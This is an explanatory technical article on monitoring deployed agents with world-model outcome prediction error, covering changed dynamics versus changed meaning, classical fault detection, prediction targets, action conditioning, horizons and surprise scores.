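# Outcome prediction error in world models as a signal that an agent's frame has failed

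## How an outcome can surprise an agent when nothing it sees is new

In artificial intelligence and control engineering, an agent is a system that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions until its task ends. For example, a delivery cart in a warehouse observes camera images and wheel speeds, and acts by driving its motor and brakes. A program that tidies a company's files is also an agent. Many agents now have a world model, a learned model that predicts what the agent will observe next from its past observations and the action it takes.

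Developers mostly use world models to train agents, which can practise faster inside the model than in the real world, and usually discard the models after training. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) propose keeping the model running once the agent is at work and comparing its predictions with what happens. The outcome prediction error is the difference between the result the agent predicted for its action and the result it observed.

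Every such prediction depends on a frame, which is the set of assumptions an agent uses to interpret its observations. These include which things matter, what each sign stands for and what each action does. In a learned agent, the frame is implicit in thousands or billions of trained parameters, so nobody can simply read it off and check it against the world, but the predictions that follow from it are easier to check. If they start to fail while everything the agent sees still looks familiar, it is reasonable to suspect that the frame is wrong.

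"Frame" is a broader term than those used in the technical literature. Researchers mostly study whether an agent is "out of distribution", which roughly means that it has met something unlike its training, but they have not agreed on what this means for a system that acts. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) lists several incompatible definitions from earlier studies. Some count only unfamiliar situations, while others count only altered consequences.

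### A cart and a records agent

Suppose a delivery cart predicts that braking from its usual speed will stop it in 2.0 m, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Overnight, a contractor polishes the floor. The floor looks the same to the cart's camera, but the average stopping distance is now 2.2 m. This is an example of changed dynamics, where the same action in the same observed situation now has different physical or computational effects.

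Suppose a records agent frees up storage by deleting files marked "archived". When its developers trained it, the label meant "no longer needed". The legal department has since started putting the same label on files it is keeping for a court case. The label looks the same and the delete command still works, but the agent is now destroying evidence. This is a case of changed meaning, in which the same observation stands for a different situation, so the same action has different consequences or a different value.

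Neither agent would notice anything odd by looking harder at what is in front of it.

### One step in three factors

Write o for what the agent observes before acting (including whatever it remembers of earlier observations), a for its action, and o' for what it observes next. The probability of one whole step is then a product:

p(o) × π(a|o) × p(o'|o,a)

The input factor, p(o), is how often the agent makes each observation. The middle factor, π(a|o), is the agent's policy, or how likely it is to choose each action when it observes o. The outcome factor, p(o'|o,a), is how likely each next observation is after the agent observes o and does a. For the cart, these are how often it approaches a loading bay, how often it brakes there, and how far it then rolls.

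An input-novelty detector checks only whether the present observation resembles the training data, so it tests the input factor, p(o). Outcome prediction error tests the outcome factor, p(o'|o,a). The polished floor changes only the outcome factor, so the input-novelty detector does not detect it.

If only the outcome factor has changed, no input detector can detect the change before the agent first acts after it. An input detector turns each observation into a score g(o) and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Until the agent acts, its observations still come from the old p(o), so the scores also keep their old distribution. At any threshold, the alarm therefore goes off as often in the changed world as in the unchanged one. The detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random changed case above a random unchanged one, is 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

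A larger network or a better measure of distance changes only g, so the argument still holds. Showing the detector the chosen action does not help either, because the agent still chooses by the same π(a|o). A single stop, however, gives the cart weak evidence that the camera could not provide. If the spread of stopping distances is still 0.2 m, a random stop on the polished floor is longer than a random stop on the old floor about 76% of the time.

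*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) formalizes this argument for models that rank company shares. The theorem uses total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. A test's hit rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most this distance, which is zero when the inputs have not changed. The theorem also covers scores pooled over many inputs, so averaging over a thousand shares or camera images does not help.

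The underlying distinction predates the paper, which does not present it as new. Statisticians who study data streams call a change over time "concept drift". *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of the field, calls a change in the outcome given the input "real drift" and a change in the inputs themselves "virtual drift". *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) disputes an earlier claim that one kind of drift is easy, arguing that nobody can detect it from inputs that do not change. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) likewise states that a detector without access to outcomes can find virtual drift, or a mixture of both kinds, but never purely real drift.

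In that work the outcome is usually a label that somebody has to supply, and a company may find it too expensive to keep labeling. An agent with a world model can check its last prediction against its next observation without a label, although it has to act first to get that observation.

### When the inputs do start to look strange

The argument about guessing holds strictly only until the agent acts. After that, each new observation depends partly on the outcome factor, so a change in dynamics can also change the inputs. A cart that keeps rolling 20 cm too far will eventually end up closer to a shelf than it ever was in training, and its camera image will then be new. The input detector then has a signal, but it arrives late and reflects the consequences of the change rather than the change itself.

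Experiments are consistent with this. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares detectors on standard simulated control tasks, including Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-link pendulum. When Acrobot's dynamics were rescaled, two input detectors did little better than guessing. The one that measured each observation's distance from the training average scored 0.537, and the one that measured how densely the training data filled the region around it scored 0.554. Forward prediction error scored 0.868. Disagreement among an ensemble of models, a common measure of model uncertainty (doubt that comes from too little training data), scored only 0.587.

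Prediction error's advantage is not always so large. When the experimenters rescaled the dynamics in LunarLander, where the agent lands a small spacecraft, the density detector scored 0.602 and prediction error scored 0.686. When they delayed the observations in the same task, both input detectors stayed within 0.01 of guessing and prediction error scored 0.688. Scores near 0.69 are far too low for a dependable alarm. Prediction error did better throughout, but its margin depended heavily on the task and the change.

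A world model is unreliable where it had little training data, so a large outcome prediction error can also mean that the observation was unfamiliar. Domberg and Schildbach interpret the error mainly as a measure of distance from the training data. In one of their simulations, a two-legged walker is moving normally when gravity rises by 50%. It drops to its knees, struggles up and falls again, and the prediction error climbs with each fall. Presumably both the stronger gravity and postures that were rare in the training data contribute to that error.

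Prashant and colleagues separate two conditions that a prediction error alone cannot distinguish. In state-based cases, the agent has reached a state it met too rarely in training, or one where outcomes are close to random. In environment-based cases, it recognises the states and actions, but the probabilities that link them have changed, so a policy it had good reason to trust gives unexpected results. They set out the possible combinations of an uncertainty check and a check on transition probability. When uncertainty is low but the transition is very improbable, the uncertainty check alone misses the problem. A large error on a familiar observation therefore suggests that the agent's frame has failed.

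Even then, an agent that sees outcomes may still fail to detect real drift. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* cites a 2023 result by Hinder and colleagues that no universal detector of real drift exists if the only signal is a model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions were.

### Changed dynamics and changed meaning inside the outcome factor

The polished floor and the relabelled files both belong to the outcome side of the formula, and one more line of algebra separates them. Let s be the actual situation, which the agent cannot see directly and must infer from o. Provided the agent picks its action from o alone,

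p(o'|o,a) = Σₛ p(s|o) × p(o'|s,a)

where the sum runs over all the situations that o might stand for. The term p(s|o) is what the observation stands for, and p(o'|s,a) is what the action does in a given situation. The polish changes what braking does. The legal department's new habit changes what "archived" stands for, and leaves the effect of a delete command exactly as it was.

The line between the two is less firm than it looks in the algebra, because it depends on what the modeller puts into s. If the modeller treats "polished" as a hidden fact about the situation, the same grey floor now stands for a slippery surface, and the cart has a problem of changed meaning. The distinction is still worth keeping because the repairs differ. The cart can learn its new braking distance from a few dozen measured stops. The records agent could delete a thousand files and learn nothing from them, because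 it needs somebody to tell it what the label now means.

The sum also shows how a change can go undetected. If two situations lead to the same next observation, shifting probability from one to the other does not change p(o'|o,a). For example, an unneeded file and a piece of evidence both disappear from the folder when the agent deletes them, so an agent that predicts only the folder's contents may never be surprised.

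### Four causes of surprise

When a prediction does fail on a familiar observation, the cause may be noise, a faulty sensor, changed dynamics or changed meaning.

Noise is variation that the agent should have expected. On the old floor, if stopping distances follow a bell curve, about 16 stops in 100 are 2.2 m or longer. A single long stop is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed, so the cart has to judge a run of stops. Willsky (1984) points out in *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems* that if the model is right, its one-step errors should form a "white" sequence, in which no error carries information about the next. The cart can use this to test whether a run of errors is only noise. A wrong model leaves a pattern in its errors, which on the polished floor scatter around plus 0.2 m instead of zero.

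A brief disturbance also belongs with the harmless cases, though it can produce a much larger error. When Domberg and Schildbach hit a flying quadcopter with a broomstick, the prediction error jumped, then fell back to its earlier level after the quadcopter rebalanced. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) define a novelty as a permanent shift in what the agent observes or in how the world responds, as opposed to a one-off error in either. They add that an agent may not meet the novelty at once, and that it may become apparent only after several actions.

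A faulty sensor is harder to tell apart from a real change. Suppose the floor hasn't changed, but the cart's distance sensor has started to read 10% too long. The cart stops in 2.0 m and records 2.2 m. The average error is the same as the one the polish produces, but the cart is stopping where it should. If it braked earlier in response, it would stop short.

Changed dynamics produce an error that is real and lasting. In another of Domberg and Schildbach's simulations, a robot arm is holding a ball at its target when the gear ratio of its elbow joint triples, so the same command turns the joint further. The average error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0. It was most visible in the elbow's speed of rotation, while parts of the arm on either side of the joint showed little or no change.

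When something familiar to an agent changes meaning, the first sign often appears elsewhere. For the records agent, it might be a request to restore a file, or an angry message from a lawyer, weeks after the deletion. Such a message counts as a prediction error only if the agent was predicting messages and connected this one with the deletion.

### Where the idea came from

Engineers began comparing predicted with measured results several decades before learned world models existed, because they wanted aircraft, spacecraft and factories to survive broken parts. The traditional safeguard was a limit check, which raises an alarm when a temperature or pressure leaves its permitted range. Isermann (2004), in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, calls these checks simple and reliable but notes that they react only after a relatively large change and rarely reveal what has gone wrong. Model-based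 methods test the relation between readings, which can be wrong even when every reading is within its normal range. Limit checks miss such faults, which is much the same weakness that input-novelty detectors have.

*Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization* (Beard, 1971), an MIT doctoral thesis, gives an early and very clear version of this idea. It proposes a "detection filter", a mathematical model that runs alongside the real machine, receives the machine's control commands and sensor readings, and produces the sensor output expected if nothing had failed. The difference between the expected and actual output is the evidence of a failure. Ordinary filters of the time estimated a machine's state and suppressed errors as far as they could, but Beard designed this one to make the errors from particular failures stand out.

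Beard's thesis already distinguished failures of the actuators (the parts that carry out commands), failures of the sensors, and changes in the machine's own dynamics. When the sensors reveal the machine's full state, an actuator failure produces an error that keeps a fixed direction in the space of possible errors, while a sensor failure generally produces one that varies within a plane. A cart with a single distance reading can't use this difference, because its error has only one dimension. The thesis also found that no filter can reliably detect a change that amounts only to a new system of coordinates for the machine's internal state, since commands and sensor readings show at most a temporary difference. This did not matter for Beard's purposes, because the machine still responded to its controls as before.

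*A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975) reviews this work, covering both purpose-built filters like Beard's and statistical tests on the prediction errors of ordinary filters. Willsky later described the general method, which is to predict the output assuming nothing has changed, subtract the prediction from the actual output, and look for anything in the remainder, called the residual, that noise would not explain. The method has hardly changed since. Engineers could write down equations for their machines, but an agent in a less orderly setting has to learn its model from data.

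The idea entered reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards, through learned models. In *Multiple Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2002), Doya, Samejima and colleagues gave an agent several modules, each with its own prediction model and controller. After every step, the agent compares the modules' predictions with what happened. The better a module predicted, the larger its "responsibility", its share in choosing the next action and in learning from the result. They tested the scheme on a simulated hunt in which the prey's direction of movement varied from trial to trial, and on a pendulum whose physical properties changed. They cite work from 1995 by Narendra, Balakrishnan and Ciliz, in which a controller switched to whichever model in a fixed set had the smallest prediction error. Domberg and Schildbach trace the idea's use in reinforcement learning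 to a later paper, *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (2006), by da Silva, Basso and colleagues.

Both earlier schemes compare models with one another. The responsibilities in Doya and colleagues' method always add up to one, so some module is given responsibility even when all of them predict badly. The method of da Silva and colleagues can also build new models of the environment, based on how well the system predicts what it observes. This comes closer to detecting that the world has changed in a way the agent has no model for.

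Twenty years later, agents make the same comparison with much larger learned models. The agent in *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) compares its world model's prediction error with a recent baseline. When the error shifts abruptly, it discards old experience from its training memory and refits the model to the new dynamics.

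## Choosing what the agent should predict

A monitor of this kind needs a prediction of the form

p(yₜ₊ₖ | oₜ, aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁)

where o and a stand for observations and actions as before, y is whatever the agent predicts, and k is the number of steps ahead. The designer has to pick the target y, decide whether the model sees the actions, and set the horizon k. The designer also has to decide whether the model is separate from the agent's policy, and whether it stays fixed while the agent works. These choices limit what the monitor can ever detect. A cart that predicts only its own stopping point will register no error when a parcel falls off the back.

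### Images and learned features

*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists pixels, learned features, objects, physical variables, rewards and values among the possible prediction targets. A raw observation, such as the next camera image, includes everything the agent can see, but most of an image has no bearing on the task. For example, a shadow moving across the warehouse floor changes thousands of pixels but doesn't affect the cart's braking.

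Many designers have the world model predict learned features instead. An encoder (a neural network trained for the purpose) compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers, and the world model predicts that list. This takes less computation and ignores some irrelevant detail, but the encoder can also discard the thing that has changed.

In *When to Trust Imagination*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both pixels and features as prediction targets on 50 simulated robot tasks. Their robot uses a world action model, which generates a video of the expected future together with the actions that go with it. In one version, the robot made a new plan whenever the camera image differed too much from the predicted image. In the other, it compared features instead. With randomized scenes, it completed 85.1% of tasks with the pixel comparison and 85.4% with the feature comparison. Both simple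 comparisons did slightly worse than a robot that carried out 64 actions per plan without checking, which completed 87.4%. The pixel comparison was also slow, at 1.16 seconds per check.

The paper explains this by distinguishing visual mismatch from actual trouble for the plan. An object can sit slightly to one side of where the video showed it without affecting the plan, while a barely visible shift in the grip can ruin the next movement. The paper therefore trains a verifier that takes the predicted video, the real image, the remaining actions and the instruction, and estimates whether those actions will still work. With the verifier, the robot succeeded 88.2% of the time, less than one percentage point above the robot that never checked, and each check took 0.015 seconds. Training required examples of failed runs and deliberately corrupted actions, so the verifier depends partly on being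 trained on the right kinds of failure.

### Reward

Reward is the number that an agent learns to maximize during training, and it measures what the designer cares about more directly than any image does. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) monitors reward without a world model. The method first records the rewards of a trained agent, which no longer learns, over thousands of episodes (complete runs of the task). These records give the average reward at each step of an episode and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the reward at each step varies and how rewards at different steps vary together. The basic test then adds up the recent rewards with weights 1ᵀΣ⁻¹, where 1 is a vector of ones, so noisy steps get little weight. It raises an alarm if the sum is too low. If the rewards follow a normal distribution and the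 change lowers every step by the same amount, no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects the change more often.

The weights matter a great deal in Pendulum, a simulated task in which the agent keeps a pole upright, because some steps have rewards up to 100,000 times more variable than others. A test on the plain average failed to detect the change even when the penalty for using the motor tripled. The weighted test detected it every time, usually within a few episodes.

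That experiment also shows an advantage of predicting reward. A higher motor penalty changes nothing the agent observes, so a model that predicted only the pole's movement would have kept predicting it correctly. Monitoring reward also avoids flagging harmless changes.

The main objection to predicting reward is that it may fall too late for the agent to recover. An episode of Pendulum lasts 200 steps, so a few episodes take several hundred. Greenberg and Mannor write that critical failures must be detected in less than one episode. Their test can raise an alarm partway through an episode, and it gave something like an early warning when they shortened the pole. The total reward rose, but the test detected small losses at the steps where reward was normally steady.

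Often there is no such early loss. The warehouse cart may lose no reward until it hits a shelf, but the first time it takes longer to stop than usual, its stopping distance will already differ from the prediction. The records agent even keeps earning reward for every file it deletes. Many deployed agents also receive no reward signal, because someone would have to keep scoring their work. Reward is therefore better as an additional prediction target than as the only one.

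### A sentence describing the expected result

An agent built on a language model can state its prediction in words. In *As Expected?*, Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026) call their version expectation-observation consistency verification (EOCV). They designed it mainly to save money, because such agents usually choose one action at a time and reread the whole history before each choice. An agent can instead write a batch of actions at once, but then it continues even when one of them fails. In one example, an agent tried to put a cup in an oven and got the reply that the oven was not open. It then switched the oven on and waited, although the cup was still outside.

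With EOCV, the agent writes up to five actions at once and adds a short expectation to each, such as "You move the glass cup to the oven." After each action, a separate program compares the expectation with the result. For text, it measures how similar their embeddings are. For images, a vision-language model judges whether the image fits the expectation. If they match, the agent takes the next action; otherwise, it discards the remaining actions and plans again from what it now sees.

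The table shows average reward out of 100, followed by token use relative to step-by-step execution. Token use is the amount of text the model reads and writes, weighted by price.

| Benchmark | Step by step | Batched, no checks | EOCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 88.8 / 1.00 | 83.6 / 0.57 | 88.6 / 0.65 |
| ScienceWorld (science tasks in text) | 89.4 / 1.00 | 82.6 / 0.41 | 88.9 / 0.69 |
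| EB-Habitat (household tasks in images) | 66.9 / 1.00 | 56.6 / 0.38 | 67.8 / 0.71 |

EOCV therefore recovers almost all the performance that batching loses and keeps a good part of the savings. A simpler agent, which replanned only when the environment reported a failure, used fewer tokens but scored 3.7 points lower than EOCV on ALFWorld and 5.2 points lower on ScienceWorld, with one language model tested on each benchmark. The written expectations evidently help catch some problems that produce no error message.

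Zhu and colleagues exempt information-seeking actions, such as looking around or examining an object, from prediction. An agent that opens a drawer to find out what is inside would usually guess the contents wrong, and the error would not show whether it understands its situation. After an information-seeking action, the agent also discards any later actions in the batch that were meant to change something, because it chose them before it had the new information. When the researchers removed the exemption in a test on ALFWorld, reward stayed the same but token use rose by about 60%.

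The exemption covers 64% of the agent's actions in the text benchmarks and 59% in EB-Habitat. The check will miss any change that shows up only in what the agent finds when it looks. A model that predicts probabilities does not need such a broad exemption, because it can spread probability over everything a drawer might plausibly contain and still give a very low probability to a drawer full of water.

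Among the actions that EOCV checked, the results matched expectations 66.78% of the time in text but only 28.55% in EB-Habitat. The low rate in EB-Habitat is partly due to the vision-language model misjudging images. The researchers labelled 300 of its decisions by hand and found that it was right in 87% of cases where the action had failed and left the scene unchanged, but in only 65% of cases where the action had succeeded and the model had to work out what was different. However, 232 of the 300 actions had in fact failed, mostly because the agent was attempting things that could not work, such as picking up a pear that was not there.

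This is no great problem for saving tokens, since a failed action is a good reason to plan again, but it is a serious problem for using mismatches as evidence that the world has changed. Zhu and colleagues did not alter the environment's rules during these runs, yet about 7 in 10 checked outcomes counted as unexpected. A single mismatch from such an agent is almost no evidence that its frame has failed. A monitor would have to measure how often mismatches normally occur and detect a rise above that rate.

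### Whether the model sees the action

A model can predict the next observation from earlier observations alone. In the notation of the previous section, it then learns

p(o'|o) = Σₐ π(a|o) × p(o'|o,a)

which averages the outcomes of all the actions that the agent might take. Suppose the cart turns left at a certain junction half the time and right the other half. A model without actions predicts "left or right, equally likely". If someone reconnects the steering backwards, the cart will turn right whenever it means to turn left, and this model will see nothing unusual. An action-conditioned prediction, which takes the chosen action as an input, is wrong at the first turn.

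The benefit depends on how much information the action adds to the model's other inputs. If a policy always takes the same action in the same observed situation, the observation already implies the action. The benefit can therefore be much smaller in simple simulated control tasks than in the following experiment.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CheckVLA*, study a simulated household robot. Its policy is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The policy commits to an action chunk, a series of actions that it issues before it reads new observations. At 50 actions per chunk and ten actions per second, the robot can move for five seconds without the policy looking again. If an object slips out of the gripper in that time, the arm continues as if it were still holding it. CheckVLA watches for this as follows:

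1. The policy commits to a chunk of actions.
2. A frozen encoder turns the latest camera images into features. A frozen world model takes these features and the remaining committed actions, and predicts the features for the next few steps.
3. When the next images arrive, the encoder converts them too, and the monitor measures how far they are from the prediction. The new features then become the starting point for fresh predictions.
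4. A small trained network combines the recent differences into a risk score, and an alarm goes off if the score passes a threshold set on successful runs.
5. The policy rewrites the rest of the chunk. This takes about three steps, during which the robot keeps following the old actions.

In the paper's illustration, an object slips at step 15. The monitor raises an alarm at step 20, and the corrected actions start at step 23. Without the monitor, the policy would not take a new observation until step 50.

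To measure what the action input contributes, the researchers disturbed the robot during 12 multi-stage tasks by pushing or moving objects, pushing the robot's base, or briefly offsetting its joints. They counted an alarm as timely if it came after the disturbance began and left enough time to start new actions while at least one of the tested repairs could still save the task. They set every detector to raise a false alarm in about 5% of episodes that would otherwise have succeeded.

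| What the detector uses | Timely recall | Task success after a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| World model with actions | 77.9% | 47.6% |
| World model without actions | 48.6% | 35.2% |
| World model trained on shuffled actions | 37.9% | 31.0% |
| Policy's internal features when it commits to a chunk | 68.6% | 43.7% |

The model trained on shuffled actions is a control. It has the same design and kinds of input as the full model, but in training each action was paired with the wrong outcome. Its poor result shows that the gain comes from knowing what the action does, and that a larger model with more inputs would not have been enough. A bad world model can also be worse than none, since the detector in the last row, which used only the policy's internal features, beat both weakened world models.

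The 77.9% warrants caution for two reasons. First, the network that computes the risk score had trained on the same three kinds of disturbance. When the researchers trained the whole monitor without one kind and then tested it on that kind, timely recall was 69% to 71%, compared with 76% to 80% for the same kinds when they were included in training. Second, the disturbances were mostly brief accidents, and a robot that drops a cup may still understand its situation. The experiment therefore shows that action-conditioned errors reveal departures from a plan, but it is only indirect evidence that they reveal a failed frame.

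Liu and colleagues also measured task success on 50 tasks from RoboCasa365, a collection of simulated kitchen tasks. The full system completed 36.1%. Almost any robot of this sort improves if its policy looks at the scene more often, so the fair comparison is with a robot that replans on a fixed timetable and calls its policy about equally often. That robot completed 27.6%, with 10.1 calls per episode against the full system's 10.2. Only part of the 8.5-point difference comes from the world model's predictions. Replacing the timetable with the alarm, with everything else unchanged, raised success by 3.9 points to 31.5%. The rest came from adjusting how much of the old plan to keep (2.6 points) and from a memory of earlier progress (2.0 points). All of these results are from simulation.

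### When a model learns to ignore the action

A model may not use the action even when it receives it as an input. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter video world model on 200 simulated tasks and studied how it failed. In one kind of failure, the predicted video looks realistic but hardly changes when the action does. They call this "action-marginalized" hallucination because the model in effect predicts the average over actions from the formula above. A monitor that relies on such predictions loses the benefit of having the action as an input and again cannot detect the reversed steering.

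Hansen and Wang test whether a model ignores actions by swapping the actions at random between examples, so that each prediction uses an action from a different example. They then divide the resulting error by the error with the correct actions. A ratio of 1 means the actions make no difference, and they count a model as ignoring actions if its ratio is below 1.1.

The usual cause is the training data. *AnyGoal* (2026) explains that when all the data comes from one policy that nearly always does the same thing in a given situation, the model can predict the outcome from the situation alone. If the cart has braked at every loading bay in its training data, "the cart slows down at loading bays" fits the data as well as "braking slows the cart down". The model has then learned the agent's habits instead of the effects of its actions.

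*UWM-JEPA* (2026) describes another way the same failure can arise, in models that predict learned features. In a common training method, the encoder that produces the training targets sees a recording that already contains the effects of the action. The model can then learn to match those targets without using its action input. The proposed remedy is to train on counterfactual targets, so that different actions have different targets.

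Hansen and Wang's remedy is to train on broader data. On ten tasks that their model had never seen, the ratio was 1.12. It rose to 2.00 after further training that included 50 runs of each task with random actions, and to 2.42 with 50 runs in which people played with the controls. Even runs in which the agent did nothing raised it to 1.55. The actions in these runs never vary, so part of the improvement presumably comes from the model learning what the new scenes look like. The ratio is therefore a good warning sign but not a pure measure of how well a model has learned the effects of actions.

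Liu and colleagues tested CheckVLA more directly. They ran the planned action and an altered one from the same saved simulator state, then compared the model's prediction for each action with both real outcomes. Each prediction was closer to its own outcome than to the other in 79.5% of 2,572 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When the altered action was to open the gripper instead of closing it, the figure was 74.8%. The model clearly uses its action input, but its predictions still fail to distinguish the consequences of different actions about one time in five.

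### How far ahead to predict

In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) produced an early benchmark that tests the choice of horizon. They used seven standard simulated environments: Acrobot, CartPole, LunarLander, and four walking or running robots called Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D. They introduced eight kinds of change in each environment, at random moments. The four sensor changes were random noise, a sensor stuck at zero, readings multiplied by a constant, and slow drift. The four dynamics changes were wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity, and altered body parts or motor power. They avoided changes that made the agent fall or crash at once, because these are trivial to detect.

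Danesh and Fern's main predictor is a recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN), where "recurrent" means that it keeps a memory of earlier observations. A quantile is the value that a given share of outcomes fall below, and a network that can produce any quantile can also produce random samples of what might happen next. To predict further ahead, the RIQN treats its own sample as the next observation and predicts again. They trained five networks for each reading, drew eight samples from each network, and used the average distance between the samples and the actual reading as the score. The RIQN did not take actions as input, so it learned the agent's habits and the environment's dynamics together.

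Averaged over the eight changes, AUROC barely differed between predictions 1, 10 and 20 steps ahead. Across the seven environments, it averaged about 0.87 at 1 step and 0.84 at 10 steps. Slow sensor drift was an important exception, and was much easier to detect with a longer horizon.

Suppose the cart's distance sensor drifts by 1 mm per step and each reading also has random noise of 5 mm. A one-step prediction starts from the latest reading, so drift makes it wrong by only 1 mm on average. A 20-step prediction starts from a reading taken 20 steps earlier, so drift makes it wrong by 20 mm on average. The noise in the difference between two readings is about 7 mm in both cases, so the drift stands out only at the longer horizon. This assumes that the model's own errors do not grow over the 20 steps, though they usually do.

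A longer horizon also delays detection. In Danesh and Fern's experiments, using a horizon of k steps typically increased the delay by about k, with no improvement in AUROC or false alarms. They argue that such a horizon imposes a delay of at least k, because a prediction made when the change happens can't be checked until k steps later. But this applies only to predictions made from that moment on. A monitor that makes a new prediction at every step can also check earlier predictions, and a sudden change such as a dead sensor can contradict those immediately.

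With one-step predictions, the RIQN took about 3 to 7 steps on average to detect a change, while reward monitoring can take several hundred, but the RIQN also raised far more false alarms. It raised them at roughly 10% of normal time steps, which Danesh and Fern consider much too high for practical use. Greenberg and Mannor allowed a 5% chance of one false alarm in 30 whole episodes of Pendulum. In most environments, changes in dynamics were also harder to detect than sensor faults. In Ant, for instance, the RIQN scored a perfect 1.00 on sensor faults and 0.78 on changed dynamics.

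More recent evidence also favours short predictions. When CheckVLA predicted a whole chunk from its first observation instead of restarting from each new one, timely recall fell from 77.9% to 62.8%. For most purposes, it seems sensible to predict a few steps ahead and restart often, adding a second, longer prediction if slow drift is a concern. A model that takes actions as input can predict only as far ahead as the agent has committed to its actions, and must discard any prediction based on actions the agent has since abandoned.

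### A separate model, held fixed

The policy itself can supply the prediction, as the language model does in EOCV and world action models do for robots. *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (Qin, Tan and Wang, 2026) keeps the video frames that the policy generated before acting and compares later camera images with them. This needs no second world model, and the stored frames also show what the robot should try to restore after a mistake.

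These frames are closer to an intention than to a forecast. The policy first generates images of how the task should go and then works out actions to fit them, so the predicted future does not depend on the actions the robot will actually perform. A mismatch may mean that the world has changed, or only that the actions were never going to produce the predicted result. The images also contain visual flaws, which a pixel comparison would count as errors. Qin and colleagues therefore train a verifier to identify which differences matter. It separated failed from successful episodes with an AUROC of 0.992, but the complete system raised task success only from 97.85% to 98.10% on one benchmark and from 72.60% to 72.98% on a harder one. A verifier can identify failed episodes very reliably but still do so too late, or when the robot has no workable way to recover.

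A policy that misreads its situation is also likely to make predictions that fit the misreading, which is an argument for using a separate model, as CheckVLA does. Liu and colleagues sorted undisturbed runs by the policy's uncertainty and the monitor's risk estimate. The quarter of runs with low uncertainty and high estimated risk contained 48% of all failures, and about three quarters of them were still recoverable when the warning came. However, a separate model can share the policy's mistaken assumptions if both were trained on similar data.

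The model that makes the predictions should stay fixed if the aim is to detect change. Suppose the cart's model corrects a tenth of its error after every stop. When the contractor polishes the floor, the average error starts at 0.2 m but falls to 0.07 m within ten stops, and is soon too small to distinguish from the noise. Gradual change is even harder to detect. If wear adds 1 mm to the stopping distance at every stop, the learning model's average error never exceeds about 1 cm. A reference model, which the developers hold fixed during deployment, would be wrong by 20 cm after 200 stops.

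A fixed model keeps producing errors after any lasting change, even once the agent has adapted to it. Liu and colleagues note that they would need to recalibrate and retest their monitor if the sensors, hardware timing or mix of tasks changed. A model that doesn't take the agent's actions as input, like Danesh and Fern's, also goes out of date whenever developers update the policy, because it learned from the old policy's behavior. A practical compromise is to keep two copies of the model, one that continues to learn and helps the agent act, and one that developers replace only after deciding that the new conditions are normal.

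## Turning prediction errors into a surprise score

Suppose the cart misses its predicted stopping point by 0.5 m, once on a dry floor and once on a wet one. On the dry floor, the standard deviation is the usual 0.2 m, so the cart misses by at least 0.5 m about once in 80 stops. On the wet floor, the standard deviation is 0.6 m, so it misses by that much in about 40% of stops. Only the miss on the dry floor is a reason to doubt the model, even though the raw error is the same both times.

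No threshold on the raw error works for both floors. With a threshold of 0.4 m, about half of all normal stops on the wet floor will trigger the alarm. With a threshold of 1.2 m, the cart can miss by five standard deviations on the dry floor without triggering it.

The robot arm that Domberg and Schildbach tested has the same problem. Their score averages the raw difference between predicted and measured readings over 16 steps. It rose to about 1.0 after they tripled the elbow's gear ratio, but it had already peaked at about 1.5 while the undamaged arm was finding and picking up the ball. Any threshold low enough to catch the fault would also have stopped the arm during a normal grasp.

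A surprise score adjusts outcome prediction error for how uncertain the prediction was. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) collects 18 ways of doing this, mostly from neuroscience.

### Standardised error and negative log-likelihood

The simplest score is the standardised error,

z = (y − μ) / σ

where y is the outcome, μ is the predicted value and σ is the predicted standard deviation. It is 2.5 for the dry floor and 0.83 for the wet one.

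A more general score is the negative log-likelihood, −log p(y), which is large when the model gave the outcome a low probability. Modirshanechi and colleagues call it Shannon surprise. It also works for predictions that have no standard deviation, such as which of three doors will open. For a bell curve, using natural logarithms, it comes to

−log p(y) = log σ + z²/2 + ½ log 2π

The log σ term is a problem for a monitor because it raises the surprise score of every outcome on a noisy floor. A stop exactly where predicted on the wet floor scores 0.41, the same as a miss of 0.3 m on the dry floor. The score also depends on the units, and rises by 4.6 if the cart measures in centimetres instead of metres.

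Both problems go away if the monitor subtracts the score it should expect on average. If the model is right, z² averages 1, so the surprise above what the model expects is

(z² − 1) / 2

| | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Predicted standard deviation | 0.2 m | 0.6 m |
| Standardised error, z | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| Average negative log-likelihood if the model is right | −0.19 | 0.91 |
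| Surprise above expectation | 2.63 | −0.15 |

The wet stop is slightly less surprising than an average wet stop, so its score is negative. The score cannot fall below −0.5, however well the prediction fits.

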